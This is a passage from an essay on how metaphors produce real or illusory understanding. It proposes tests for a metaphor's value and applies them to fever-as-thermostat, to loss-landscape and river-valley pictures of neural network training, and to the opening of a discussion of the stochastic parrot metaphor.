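People need some signal that they can stop looking, since nobody has time to get to the bottom of everything. But if something feels clear before they have discovered its faults, they may stop too early and never discover them. Nguyen distinguishes the pleasure of the moment when things suddenly seem to make sense from the continuing pleasure of being able to categorise and explain things easily. Conspiracy theories can provide both, because their inventors don't have to make them fit the facts. One believer in a flat Earth told CNN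 that the universe now felt "more manageable".

A metaphor can have this effect without anyone intending it. Nguyen compares it to an excellent pastry shop, which can ruin a person's diet even though the baker only wants to make good pastries. A teacher may likewise mean well when she describes the immune system as an army. Her pupils can then explain a fever as a battle and a recovery as a victory so quickly that they may never ask how the immune system tells the body's own cells from invaders. The metaphor does not answer this question, but it makes the question feel less urgent.

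Metaphors can also make people inquire further. Boyd valued the computer metaphor partly because it gave psychologists new questions to investigate. So the effect must depend on whether someone treats the metaphor as an answer or as a guess. Nguyen presents his account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more evidence. Griffin and colleagues suggest that an analogy might similarly make students read less carefully or skip restudying. Judgments and test scores alone can't show when a reader stopped thinking, but Griffin and colleagues propose testing their suggestion by tracking eye movements and restudy.

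Nguyen accepts that scientists working over generations should follow Trout and rely on tests and predictions. But he thinks Trout's advice assumes that people have almost unlimited time. A voter who has to choose a candidate by Tuesday can't test every explanation of inflation, so she needs to know when the feeling of clarity deserves some trust.

### When the feeling deserves some trust

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski claimed in 2001 that people always know when they understand something. Stephen Grimm defended Trout's view against her in 2012, and the experiments on zippers and geology also count against her claim. Although the feeling of understanding is fallible, it can be reliable in some conditions. Trout allows that people judge their own accuracy well when they have a good theory of the process. Nguyen cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach (2010), who found that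 fluency is a useful guide to truth when most of the statements people encounter are true.

How reliably a feeling of clarity identifies a good metaphor depends on how common good metaphors are in the source. Suppose a textbook contains 100 metaphors, 80 good and 20 misleading, and that 90% of the good ones and 60% of the misleading ones feel clear to a reader. Then 72 good metaphors and 12 misleading ones will feel clear, so about 86% of the metaphors that feel clear will be good. On a website where only 30 of 100 metaphors are good, 27 good ones and 42 misleading ones will feel clear at the same rates, so only 39% of those that feel clear will be good. The reader may feel equally sure in both places. If misleading metaphors felt clear as often as good ones, she would learn nothing from the feeling that she couldn't learn from the proportions alone.

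Feedback also helps, because people can learn to trust a cue less after it has misled them. A bridge builder who relies on a bad metaphor will find out when the bridge falls down, but someone who explains politics or morality with one may never get such a clear correction.

In *Making sense of understanding* (2004), Henk de Regt replied to Trout that understanding matters to science even if the feeling of it does not. On his pragmatic view, understanding depends on what scientists can do with a theory. In 2005, he and Dennis Dieks proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation.

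De Regt and Dieks use the example of the theory that a gas is a swarm of moving molecules. Heating a gas in a sealed, rigid container makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, which raises the pressure. A physicist can see this without numbers, but she needs the gas law to find out that heating the gas from 300 to 360 kelvin raises the pressure by a fifth. She may feel a thrill when she sees why the pressure rises, or feel nothing because she has seen it so often, but on de Regt's account this makes no difference to whether she understands the theory.

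This account explains why a metaphor can be valuable to a scientist. Thinking of molecules as billiard balls is one way to see that the pressure will rise. But people can also foresee the consequences of a false theory. A chemist who believed in phlogiston could say without calculation what should happen when something burned. De Regt therefore distinguishes understanding a theory from understanding the phenomenon it describes. Trout replied in 2005 that de Regt had overlooked Trout's distinction between genuine and counterfeit understanding. He also argued that an account based on scientists' skills obscures what makes an explanation good.

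The dispute is partly about whether understanding is the same for everyone or varies with context, but judging a metaphor doesn't require settling that question. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places Trout and de Regt at opposite ends of a spectrum, but notes that both identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions. Both would therefore ask whether a reader who compares a glacier to honey can predict which way the ice will move if more snow falls in the middle.

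## How to test whether a metaphor has given understanding

If understanding shows in what people can do, we have to give readers a task to test whether a metaphor has helped them understand. Philosophers who treat understanding as an ability have described what such tasks might be, and their accounts suggest five tests.

### Understanding as an ability

Before he described understanding as compression, Wilkenfeld proposed in *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013) that understanding something means having a representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways. Mental manipulation is enough. An astronomer can't move a planet, but she can work out what would happen if it were closer to the sun.

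In *Understanding as Usability and Context‑Sensitivity to Interests*, Søndergaard (2023) builds on this account. For him, manipulating a representation includes correcting mistakes in it and applying it to cases. In one of his examples, a husband reorganises the kitchen and expects his wife to be happy about it. If she is angry, he has not understood her, whether he based his prediction on a theory of her character or on imagining himself in her place.

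Alison Hills argued in 2016 that understanding why something is so takes more than a correct belief about the reason. It also takes control of the connection between the reason and the result. A child who hears that the pond froze because the night was cold can repeat this correctly. If she understands it, she should also be able to say why the puddle froze, and to expect ice when another cold night is forecast.

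In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) says that people can show they understand something by intervening in it successfully, predicting what it will do, or explaining it. He treats explanations as answers to questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The more of these questions a person can answer, and the more varied they are, the better she understands. He also points out that people judge someone's understanding by her performance, not by guessing what is in her head. Judging performance is a practical way to test metaphors, because nobody knows how to count a reader's mental representations.

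How much a person must be able to do to count as understanding something depends on why someone is asking. In Wilkenfeld's example, a student who scores 4 out of 5 on a high-school calculus exam understands calculus well enough for a summer job but not for a professorship. So before writing any questions, a tester should decide what a metaphor's readers need to be able to do.

### Five tests

The brain normally keeps the body at about 37°C by making it produce heat when it is colder and lose heat when it is warmer. During an infection, immune signals raise this target temperature, say to 39°C. A teacher might compare this to turning up a house's thermostat to explain why a patient shivers and asks for a blanket when his temperature is still normal.

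The table shows how a pupil might pass or fail each test.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction:** what happens when the infection ends? | The setting drops to 37°C while the body is still at 39°C, so the patient feels hot and sweats. | "He gets better." |
| **Intervention:** what happens if someone sponges a shivering patient with cold water? | He shivers harder, because his body is now even further below its setting. | "The fever stops, because the water takes the heat away." |
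| **Mapping:** what corresponds to what? | The setting is the temperature the brain defends, the thermometer is the nerve cells that sense temperature, and the heater is the shivering muscles. | "The body is like a thermostat." |
| **Limits:** where does the likeness end? | A simple thermostat only turns a heater on and off. The body can also sweat and change the blood flow to the skin. | "It's only a metaphor." |
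| **Literal rival:** does the metaphor do better than a plain explanation of the same length? | Pupils who read the metaphor answer more questions correctly. | They answer no more questions correctly, though they may have enjoyed the text more. |

The prediction test needs a case that the teacher did not use to introduce the metaphor. She has already explained the shivering, so a pupil could repeat what she said. The question must also be about fevers, not thermostats. Ylikoski suggests that scientists sometimes confuse understanding a theory with understanding the phenomenon it describes, and a pupil who can talk fluently about heating systems may make a similar mistake. Even the question about sweating is not ideal, since many people remember sweating at the end of a fever. The tester should put the same questions to people who have read no explanation, to find out how many they can answer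 without one.

An intervention question can separate people who know what usually happens from people who know what depends on what. For example, a nurse who has noticed that ibuprofen brings down a high temperature may conclude that it would help someone with heatstroke. But ibuprofen works by lowering the body's temperature setting. In heatstroke that setting is normal and the body can't get rid of heat fast enough, so the patient needs cooling. A pupil who has understood the thermostat comparison can probably work this out if someone tells her what ibuprofen does.

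Vague questions make both tests harder to mark. "Why does he have a fever?" has several correct answers, including that he caught flu. Ylikoski recommends stating questions as contrasts. "Why is he shivering rather than sweating?" makes it much clearer which fact the pupil has to explain.

Asking someone to state the mapping is a less conclusive test, because a pupil can memorise the correspondences without being able to use them. Someone else may predict and intervene well but be unable to put the mapping into words. Ylikoski counts this as understanding, though he thinks science requires people to make their knowledge explicit. Asking for the mapping is probably most useful for finding out why someone gave a wrong answer. For example, a pupil who thinks the heater corresponds to the germs will expect a fever to end as soon as the germs stop producing heat.

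It may be unfair to ask a beginner where the metaphor stops being accurate, since she can't learn this from the metaphor itself. If her teacher hasn't told her, she might answer well by asking, for example, whether the body has one setting or several, which physiologists also disagree about.

Of the five tests, only the comparison with a literal explanation needs two groups of readers. Without this comparison, a teacher could credit the metaphor with what her pupils would have learned from any clear paragraph about fever. The two texts should be equally long, because an analogy usually adds words and reading time. They should also be equally good, which is harder if the same person writes both and prefers the metaphor.

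The order of the questions matters as well. Ylikoski cites psychological research showing that people think an event much more probable once they have an explanatory story about it. A tester should therefore first ask readers how well they have understood, then ask for predictions, and then ask for explanations.

### A constructed comparison

Suppose a researcher gives three groups of pupils equally long texts about fever. The first text is entirely literal. The second replaces some of the literal detail with only the statement that a fever is like a thermostat turned up. The third uses that space to explain how the parts of a thermostat correspond to the parts of the body's temperature control. The pupils predict how many of five questions they will get right, then answer them.

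| Text | Mean judgment | Mean score | Judgment compared with literal text | Score compared with literal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| literal | 3.0 | 2.4 | | |
| bare analogy | 3.6 | 2.5 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| analogy with mapping | 3.4 | 3.3 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

Pupils who read the bare analogy feel that they understand considerably more than those who read the literal text, but they score almost the same. With the mapping, pupils' sense of understanding rises less but their scores rise much more, so they overestimate themselves by only 0.1 of a question, compared with 1.1 for the bare analogy. If the teacher asked pupils which text made fevers clearest, their answers would probably lead her to choose the bare analogy.

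She would also need enough pupils to trust the differences. With 50 in each group and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, two mean scores would have to differ by about half a point for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The gain of 0.9 is well above that threshold, but the 0.1 could be due to chance.

The bare analogy can mislead pupils as well as waste space. Suppose the comparison with a thermostat gives the right answer to three of the questions and the wrong answer to the other two. One of those two might be whether the body starts to sweat at exactly the temperature at which it stops shivering. A simple thermostat has a single switching point, so a pupil who relies on it may say yes, but the body does neither within a small range of temperatures.

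| Text | Three questions where the analogy holds | Two questions where it fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| literal | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| bare analogy | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| analogy with mapping | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

The bare analogy has improved pupils' answers to some questions and worsened their answers to others. Where it fails, pupils who read it get a quarter of the answers right, compared with half for those who read the literal text. The total score doesn't show this because the 0.6 gained and the 0.5 lost almost cancel out. Gentner and Gentner could see that each analogy for electricity suited different circuits only because they scored questions about batteries and resistors separately.

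The total also depends on which questions the researcher chooses. At the same rates of success, on a test with four questions where the analogy holds and one where it fails, the bare analogy would score about 2.9 and the literal text 2.4. With one question where it holds and four where it fails, the bare analogy would score about 1.7 and the literal text 2.5. So a researcher who likes the metaphor can make it look good without falsifying anything. To prevent this, she could have someone who has not seen the metaphor write the questions, then classify them herself before anyone takes the test.

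Averaging over pupils can also hide harm. The mean would be 2.5 if half the pupils scored 3.4 and half scored 1.6, perhaps because some knew how a thermostat works and others thought turning it up further heats a house faster.

### Helping a person and helping a field

A metaphor can fail all these tests and still be useful to science. In the early twentieth century, the German physician Paul Ehrlich hoped to find "magic bullets", chemicals that would attack a microbe without harming the patient. His laboratory tested hundreds of arsenic compounds, and in 1909 it found one that cured syphilis in rabbits. Ehrlich had a theory of how drugs attach to cells, but the phrase "magic bullet" contains none of it. Someone who knew only the phrase could not have predicted which compound would work or explained why. The phrase was useful because it gave researchers a goal, and one of the compounds they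 tested met it.

A metaphor's heuristic value is its usefulness in suggesting what to investigate. The five tests given to individual readers do not measure this, and a metaphor can help readers pass them without having heuristic value. For example, comparing a glacier to honey may help every student in a geology class without suggesting anything new to geologists.

Ylikoski makes a related distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it. He thinks scientists mostly choose which theory to work on next, so they care more about what a theory might achieve than about what it has explained so far. Someone could reasonably pursue a metaphor without accepting any conclusion from it. However, a metaphor's promise is much harder to assess than a pupil's answers. Ylikoski warns that people can judge their own theory by its promise and rival theories by what they have achieved. A fairer way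 to assess a metaphor's heuristic value would be to list the experiments it suggested, including the ones that failed, and ask whether researchers would have thought of them anyway.

A successful experiment does not show that the person who proposed it understood the subject. Søndergaard discusses an imaginary scientist, Cindy, who firmly believes in fairies and succeeds by luck when she applies her theory. The case is meant to show that satisfying scientific interests is not enough for understanding. If her results hold up, other scientists may use them to work out what is really going on, so her belief may help the field without giving her any understanding.

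The division of labour in science also makes it harder to tell what a field understands. Ylikoski notes that scientists have to judge work outside their own speciality by indirect signs such as reputation, and may overestimate what the community understands. A metaphor that everyone in a field uses might make this worse, because each researcher can assume that somebody else knows how it maps onto the system. Asking a few of them to write the mapping down could help show whether they know it themselves.

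### Whether the tests reward shallow prediction

Some philosophers object that people can give the right answers without understanding anything. Wilkenfeld remembers a fellow student who memorised an entire proof about a logical system and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. An examiner who asked only for the proof could not have told him apart from an experienced logician.

A better exam could change one rule of the system and ask which steps still work. Asking for predictions about new cases serves the same purpose, so the teacher should not ask about shivering again.

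But any exam has a finite number of questions, so a large enough table of answers could cover them all. Chen and colleagues invent two scientists who disagree about such cases. Dr Benchmark thinks good performance is at least part of understanding. Dr Decode thinks it is only indirect evidence of understanding, which depends on whether the system has captured the process that produces the data. Someone testing a metaphor doesn't have to settle this dispute, because pupils can't memorise answers to many questions they have never seen. Their success on varied new questions is therefore good evidence of understanding even if Dr Decode is right.

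The objection is harder to answer when a false theory predicts well. In *Muddy understanding*, Wilkenfeld points out that when Copernicus first put the sun at the centre, his predictions were less accurate than those of astronomers who followed Ptolemy. If understanding were only a matter of predicting well, the Ptolemaic astronomers would have understood better than Copernicus why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, which Wilkenfeld finds implausible. He also imagines a world where people foretell the future from animals' livers and, entirely by chance, are always right about where Venus will appear.

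Asking what would happen if things were different helps with both cases. If the Earth stopped in its orbit, Mars would no longer appear to move backwards, because its apparent reversals happen when the Earth overtakes it. A follower of Copernicus could work this out, but a follower of Ptolemy would say that the Earth is already standing still. The liver readers could say where Venus will be tomorrow, but to explain what would make it appear somewhere else, they would have to talk about the gods. Ylikoski treats prediction as only one criterion of understanding, so he can accept that these people predict well and still deny that they understand much.

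A weakness of this reply is that nobody in the sixteenth century could have stopped the Earth to see who was right. A tester can mark answers only against what people already know or can find out. This is seldom a problem for a teacher explaining fevers, but it is a serious problem for researchers who use a metaphor because they have no settled theory.

Wilkenfeld responded by counting accuracy as a separate merit, which he came to think his 2013 account had undervalued. In his view, the relative importance of accuracy and ability depends on the context, so ability matters more for building a bridge and accuracy more for writing a theoretical physics textbook. Søndergaard disagrees, and argues that accuracy improves understanding only because accurate representations are more usable. On either view, a pupil who predicts every stage of a fever but believes that there is a small dial in the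 brain still has something to learn. Søndergaard would add that correcting this belief matters only if she might one day need to do something that it would lead her to get wrong.

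## Picturing the training of a network as movement downhill

Researchers have no settled theory of what training does to a large neural network, so they often reason about it with a metaphor. The most common one pictures training as a ball rolling down into a valley. The mapping is easy to state:

| Landscape | Training |
|---|---|
| a position on the ground | one setting of all the network's weights |
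| the height there | the loss with those weights |
| the slope there | the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight |
| the ball moving downhill | the training program updating the weights |
| the bottom of a valley | a minimum, from which no small change lowers the loss |

The metaphor gets the basic rule of training right:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

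Suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is (w − 3)². At w = 5 the loss is 4 and the gradient is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4. With a step size of 0.1, the program moves w to 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 4.6, and the loss falls to 2.56. The step goes downhill because the rule subtracts the gradient.

A beginner can infer several other true things from the picture. The program needs only the slope at its current position, not the shape of the whole landscape. Where it ends up may depend on where it started, and it may stop somewhere other than the lowest point.

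The comparison with a ball is a little off, because a ball gathers speed while the plain rule uses only the current slope. Engineers often add a momentum term that carries over part of the previous step. They also usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so each step goes in a slightly wrong direction. A hiker in fog with an unreliable compass would be a closer comparison.

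### Valleys in many dimensions

A ball on a hillside can move in two horizontal directions, but a network has one direction for every weight. Someone who pictures ordinary hills will probably worry that training will get stuck in a high valley when there are lower ones beyond the ridge. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) that this worry comes from intuitions about low-dimensional space.

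The argument depends on curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as one moves in a given direction. Curvature is positive where the ground curves upwards, as in a bowl, and negative where it curves downwards, as on a hilltop. A level point is normally a valley bottom only if the curvature is positive in every direction. If it is positive in some directions and negative in others, the point is a saddle point, like a mountain pass.

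As a toy case, suppose that each of N curvatures is independently as likely to be positive as negative. The chance that all of them are positive is

2⁻ᴺ

Suppose that at a level place in the landscape, each direction is equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others. The chance that every direction curves up is then 1 in 4 for two directions, about 1 in 1,000 for ten, and less than 1 in 10³⁰ for a hundred. On these assumptions, almost every level place in a large network's landscape would be a saddle, curving up in some directions and down in others.

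But curvatures, unlike coin tosses, need not have even odds. If each had a 99% chance of being positive, ten of them would all be positive about 90% of the time. Dauphin and colleagues therefore relied on results about random functions in which the signs of the curvatures depend on the height. In those functions, level places with a high loss nearly always have some negative curvatures, and any valley bottoms are likely to be almost as low as the lowest one. Dauphin and colleagues found the same trend in small networks that classified shrunken images, though the curvatures did not exactly follow the distribution that the theory predicts. These networks had only one hidden layer, so the result only suggests that the same may be true of a language model.

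Dauphin and colleagues concluded that saddles and the plateaus around them are a more serious obstacle than high valleys. One of their examples is the loss 5x² − y², which has a saddle at x = y = 0. If y starts at 0.001 and the step size is 0.01, each step increases y by only 2%, so it takes about 350 steps to reach 1. The loss barely changes for most of that time, and an engineer could easily think training had reached the bottom of a valley. Switching to Newton's method, which rescales each step by the curvature, would make things worse because on this loss it jumps straight to the saddle.

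Two groups of researchers found in 2018 that the valleys may not be separate. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights. Halfway along a straight line between one pair, the error on test images reached 90%, no better than guessing among ten categories, as if a ridge separated two valleys. They then connected the pair through a point off the line, which they adjusted to lower the average loss along the path. The error stayed nearly constant along the resulting path, which bent only at that point.

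Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found such paths with a method that physicists use for molecules. They connected two trained networks with a chain of intermediate settings, then adjusted the chain to lower the loss along it. The training loss stayed almost flat along the resulting path, although the error rate on test images rose slightly. They suggest viewing minima as points in one connected region of low loss rather than as the bottoms of separate valleys.

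A ridge that blocks a walker on a map may be easy to go around when there are a million other directions. These experiments covered only a sample of image classifiers, so they don't prove that all good solutions are connected. But Garipov and colleagues used the corrected picture to reason that an engineer could move a trained network around inside the low-loss region, save several versions and combine their predictions, without training each version from scratch. On a large image collection, this method improved the error rate of an already trained network by 0.56% with five extra passes through the data.

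### The width of a valley

Many researchers have thought that a network in a wide valley will do better on new examples than one in a narrow valley. New examples produce a slightly different landscape, so the valley may shift. The shift barely changes the height of a network on a wide, flat floor, but it can leave a network in a narrow valley some way up the wall.

The trouble is that hills have a width in metres, while the distance between two settings of a network depends on how one chooses to measure the weights. Take a network that multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b. If the input is 1 and the right answer is 1, the loss is

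½(ab − 1)²

The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a loss of zero, but the valley looks much narrower around the second. The largest curvature at a minimum of this loss is a² + b², which is 2 for the first setting and 100.01 for the second. If b rises by 0.1, the loss rises to 0.005 from the first setting and to 0.5 from the second. Both settings still compute the same function, because each multiplies every input by 1, so they must do equally well on new examples.

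In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues studied networks whose units replace negative totals with zero. In these networks, multiplying all the weights into a layer by ten and dividing all the weights out of it by ten leaves the output unchanged. They proved that, with a suitable multiplier, this rescaling can turn almost any minimum into an equally good one that is as sharp as one likes. They also found that every minimum is infinitely flat under another common definition, which measures the volume of the surrounding low-loss region. So sharpness, measured in these ways, can't by itself explain why a network does well on new examples.

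Dinh and colleagues did not deny that flatness and good performance often go together in practice. Researchers had observed that networks that perform well after ordinary training tend to have flatter minima, and such training may seldom reach lopsided settings such as (10, 0.1). Dinh and colleagues asked for a definition of flatness that accounts for the choice of measurement.

One repair, used in several later measures of sharpness, is to change each weight by a percentage of its size. Raising b by 10% gives ab = 1.1 and a loss of 0.005 in both settings, so they now count as equally sharp. But a better measure does not show that wide valleys are good. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) studied small two-layer networks and found that whether flatness guarantees good performance on new examples depends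 on the data and the design of the network. In some cases it does, but in others some of the flattest solutions perform badly. Training methods designed to find flat places sometimes avoid these bad solutions anyway, so something besides flatness must be helping.

### Steps that jump across the valley

A ball touches all the ground between two points, but a training program jumps from one setting to the next. Suppose the loss is ½λx², where x is the distance from the bottom of the valley and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so with a step size of η

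new x = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Each step multiplies the distance by the same number. The table shows what happens when the curvature is 20 and training starts at x = 1.

| Step size η | Multiplier 1 − 20η | x after one, two and three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 |
| 0.09 | −0.8 | −0.8, 0.64, −0.512 |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | −1.2, 1.44, −1.728 |

With the smallest step size, x moves steadily towards the bottom. With the next one, it jumps across the valley at every step but lands lower each time. With the largest, it lands higher each time and never settles. The descent is stable only when the curvature λ is below 2/η, where η is the step size.

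In the experiments in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the steepness of the valley adjusted to the step size. An engineer picturing a valley might expect to do the reverse, measuring the steepness and choosing a step size to suit it. They computed each step from all the training examples, which removes the noise from random batches, and tracked the sharpness, meaning the largest curvature. The sharpness usually rose until it reached about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stayed at or just above that value.

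In one run the step size was 0.01, so the limit on sharpness was 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing from side to side by growing amounts, as in the last row of the table, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped. Training then recovered, and the loss continued to fall over the long run while going up and down over short periods. On a fixed valley of the form ½λx², the swings would have kept growing.

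After the sharpness had settled near 200, Cohen and colleagues cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped only near the new limit of 300. The image of a ball rolling smoothly into a valley doesn't account for this, because a ball has no step size that could affect the shape of the valley. A small enough step size kept the sharpness below its limit, but in one comparison training took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

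The effect is compatible with picturing training as movement on a landscape, but not with smooth rolling or a valley whose curvature never changes. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function on which descent behaves the same way, and proved why it ends with a sharpness close to 2/η. Cohen and colleagues could not explain why the sharpness keeps rising in the first place. They also warn that engineers almost never compute steps from all the examples at once, and that with random batches the sharpness does not settle at a fixed value.

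### A river at the bottom of the valley

Engineers have long known that they can often get a better model by reducing the step size during training. The usual schedule reduces it gradually, following a cosine curve. A newer one, called warmup-stable-decay, raises the step size at the start, holds it high for most of the run and then cuts it quickly. During the long middle phase, the loss stays higher than with the cosine schedule, so the run seems to be going badly. But when the step size falls, the loss drops sharply and often ends up lower than with the cosine schedule.

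Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this with what they call a river valley metaphor. The landscape is a steep-sided valley with a river at the bottom, and the river itself runs gently downhill. Large steps make the weights bounce between the hillsides but also carry them quickly downstream. Small steps let them settle near the water, where they move slowly. The simplest landscape of this kind is

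loss = ½λx² − y

where x is the distance from the river and y the distance downstream. The downstream slope is the same everywhere, so each step moves y forward by exactly the step size. Wen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the extra loss from bouncing is roughly proportional to the step size. Suppose, to invent some figures, that it is 20 at a step size of 0.1 and therefore 2 at a step size of 0.01. The table compares three runs that begin on the river with a loss of zero.

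| Run | Loss from position along the river | Extra loss from bouncing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps of 0.01 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 steps of 0.1 | −10 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 steps of 0.1, then a few small ones to settle | about −10 | 2 | about −8 |

The training run with large steps seems to be doing the worst until the step size falls, and then it turns out to be well ahead. Someone who pictured a ball in a simple bowl would notice only the run's high loss and miss its progress.

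Wen and colleagues tested the picture on a language model with 124 million weights. They took two copies of the model from different times in training and measured the loss at points on a straight line between them. If the weights had been bouncing between hillsides, the line should cross the valley, and the loss should dip in the middle. They found this dip when both copies came from the phase with a high step size. When the line ran from the start of the decay phase to its end, the loss fell smoothly, as expected if the weights were moving down the hillside.

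They also proposed a reason for the valley's shape. Some words are nearly certain given what comes before, while after "I am" almost anything could follow. They invented a language in which the model has to predict a resident's name from the name of a city. For a simple model of this language, they proved that the total curvature belonging to a city is

1 − (the sum of the squares of its names' probabilities)

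If 90% of residents have one name and 10% another, this is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. For a more uncertain city, with ten equally common names, it is 0.9, so that city's part of the landscape curves five times as much. The predictable cities form the river, and the uncertain ones form the hillsides. When Wen and colleagues trained a real language model on sentences in this language, reducing the step size tended to help more with the uncertain cities, though the correlation was moderate (0.39).

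The picture also led Wen and colleagues to propose a change in practice. To train a finished model further, engineers used to go back to the copy saved before the step size fell. But the small steps also move the weights downstream, so the new method continues from the finished model. In tests on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, its final losses were within 0.006 of those from separate runs with a cosine schedule for each length of training, and in all but the smallest comparison they were slightly lower than those from the older procedure.

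### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Several groups arrived at similar pictures for different reasons. *Through the River* (2025) lists "ravine", "basin" and "ill-conditioned valley" among the related terms. According to *AMUSE* (2026), a paper proposing a new training method, researchers have tested the idea by restricting the directions in which the weights can move. Steps confined to the few steepest directions failed to reduce the loss, while steps confined to the many flatter ones still worked. This goes against the ball picture, in which the steepest way down is best. The river can also bend. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) uses an example in which it winds like a sine wave, so progress depends on how fast the weights can follow the bends.

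Two studies from the autumn of 2026 measured the landscape during the training of language models. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the sharpness rose quickly after the first update and then fell steeply, whereas Cohen and colleagues had mostly seen it rise. The fall would explain why engineers begin with small steps, because large ones are unstable while the sharpness is high. When Zhou and colleagues cut this warm-up to 16 steps, the loss jumped and then stalled.

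Zhou and colleagues also predicted from this that a larger maximum step size needs a proportionally longer warm-up. The prediction held for maximum step sizes between 1/2,048 and 1/256 but failed at 1/128. They also found that small batches lead to wider valleys and large batches to deeper ones. Small batches give noisier gradients, and the picture of a smoothly rolling ball omits this noise.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, checked whether the limit on step size matters for language models with up to 787 million weights. At various points in training, they replaced the real landscape with a fixed one that had the same slope and curvature at that point, and simulated training on it. After they removed the effect of negative curvature, the simulation typically stayed stable at the step size in use but diverged at a slightly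 larger one, even though real training still worked at the larger size. So these models also train close to the limit, except when the step size or the batch is small enough.

The negative curvature is also a problem for the picture of a simple valley. In every run, Cai and colleagues found directions in which the ground curves downwards, like a ridge. If the curvature in such a direction is −10 and the step size is 0.01, each step on a fixed landscape multiplies the distance from the ridge by 1.1, so 100 steps multiply it by nearly 14,000. A smaller step size only delays this. Real training stays stable, so the ground must change shape as the weights move, and its shape at their current position is a poor guide to where they will be many steps later.

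### Training as heat

Some researchers compare training to a physical system with a temperature. *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (2025), named after the claim that hot water sometimes freezes sooner than cold, applies this to the river valley. The step size plays the part of temperature, because larger steps shake the weights more. Let c be the height of the river at some point and a the steepness of the walls there. Averaging over the shaking gives a quantity that physicists call free energy, which for this model is, apart from a constant,

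F = c + ½η ln a

The weights tend to drift towards lower free energy, which is not always lower ground. Suppose the river drops by 1 while the walls become ten times as steep. With a step size of η = 1, the narrowing adds about 1.15, so the free energy rises and the weights tend to stay upstream. With η = 0.1, it adds only about 0.12, so the free energy falls and they go downstream. In the simplest river valley, larger steps always make faster progress, so the comparison with heat adds a prediction that an engineer could test.

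Physical terms can also get more credit than they deserve. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a forum post, discusses singular learning theory, which describes how networks learn using mathematics similar to that of physics. The theory's predictions become exact as the amount of data grows without limit while the network stays the same size. The post argues that real networks have too many weights for this limit to be a safe guide, and describes two simple learning problems where the predictions fail. It still recommends measuring physical quantities such as free energy in networks, but warns against treating every interesting measurement as support for the theory.

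### The metaphor before and after revision

The image of a ball rolling downhill helps a beginner understand what the update rule does, but it misleads her when she has to interpret a real run. She may mistake a plateau for the bottom of a valley, or think something is wrong whenever the loss goes up. She would also expect a smaller step size to slow training down, and so would not foresee the sudden drop in loss at the end of a warmup-stable-decay run, when the step size shrinks.

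The river valley lets an engineer answer questions like these, including some about what would happen if she intervened. The sudden drop is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because engineers already knew about the drop before Wen and colleagues explained it. The line between two saved copies and the revised schedule are better evidence. The proofs assume that the river changes direction only slowly and, for training with noise, that it is perfectly straight. Wen and colleagues have not shown that these assumptions hold for real language models.

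An engineer could choose a learning-rate schedule without picturing the river. She would only need to know that the loss changes quickly when some combinations of weights change and slowly when others do, and that large steps cause fluctuations in the first kind and progress in the second. Most people would probably find the river easier to remember and reason with, but nobody seems to have tested this by giving the two explanations to different groups of engineers.

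Height in the ball and river metaphors represents only the loss, so neither metaphor shows what a network has learned. Draxler and colleagues connected image classifiers by nearly level paths, but the classifiers differed in which images they got wrong. For the larger networks, at most 70% of the mistakes were the same.

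## Describing language models as parrots, compressed files, role-players and minds

People use metaphors other than the landscape and the river to predict how a finished language model will answer a question. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of how people describe AI in policy debates, lists 55 metaphors for AI, including a judge, an alien, a mirror and the new electricity. A few have become famous, and people who accept different ones expect different things from the same model.

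### The stochastic parrot

The parrot metaphor comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which advised developers of ever larger language models to weigh the environmental impact and financial cost first, and to choose and document their training text with care. The paper described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely the forms are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. In the metaphor, the phrases a parrot has heard correspond to the training text, its choice of what to say corresponds to the random pick of the next token, and the owner who thinks the bird is greeting her corresponds to the user.

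People draw two separate claims from this comparison. The first, about meaning, is that the model's words don't refer to anything for the model itself. The second, about performance, is that the model can do little more than recombine the text it was trained on.

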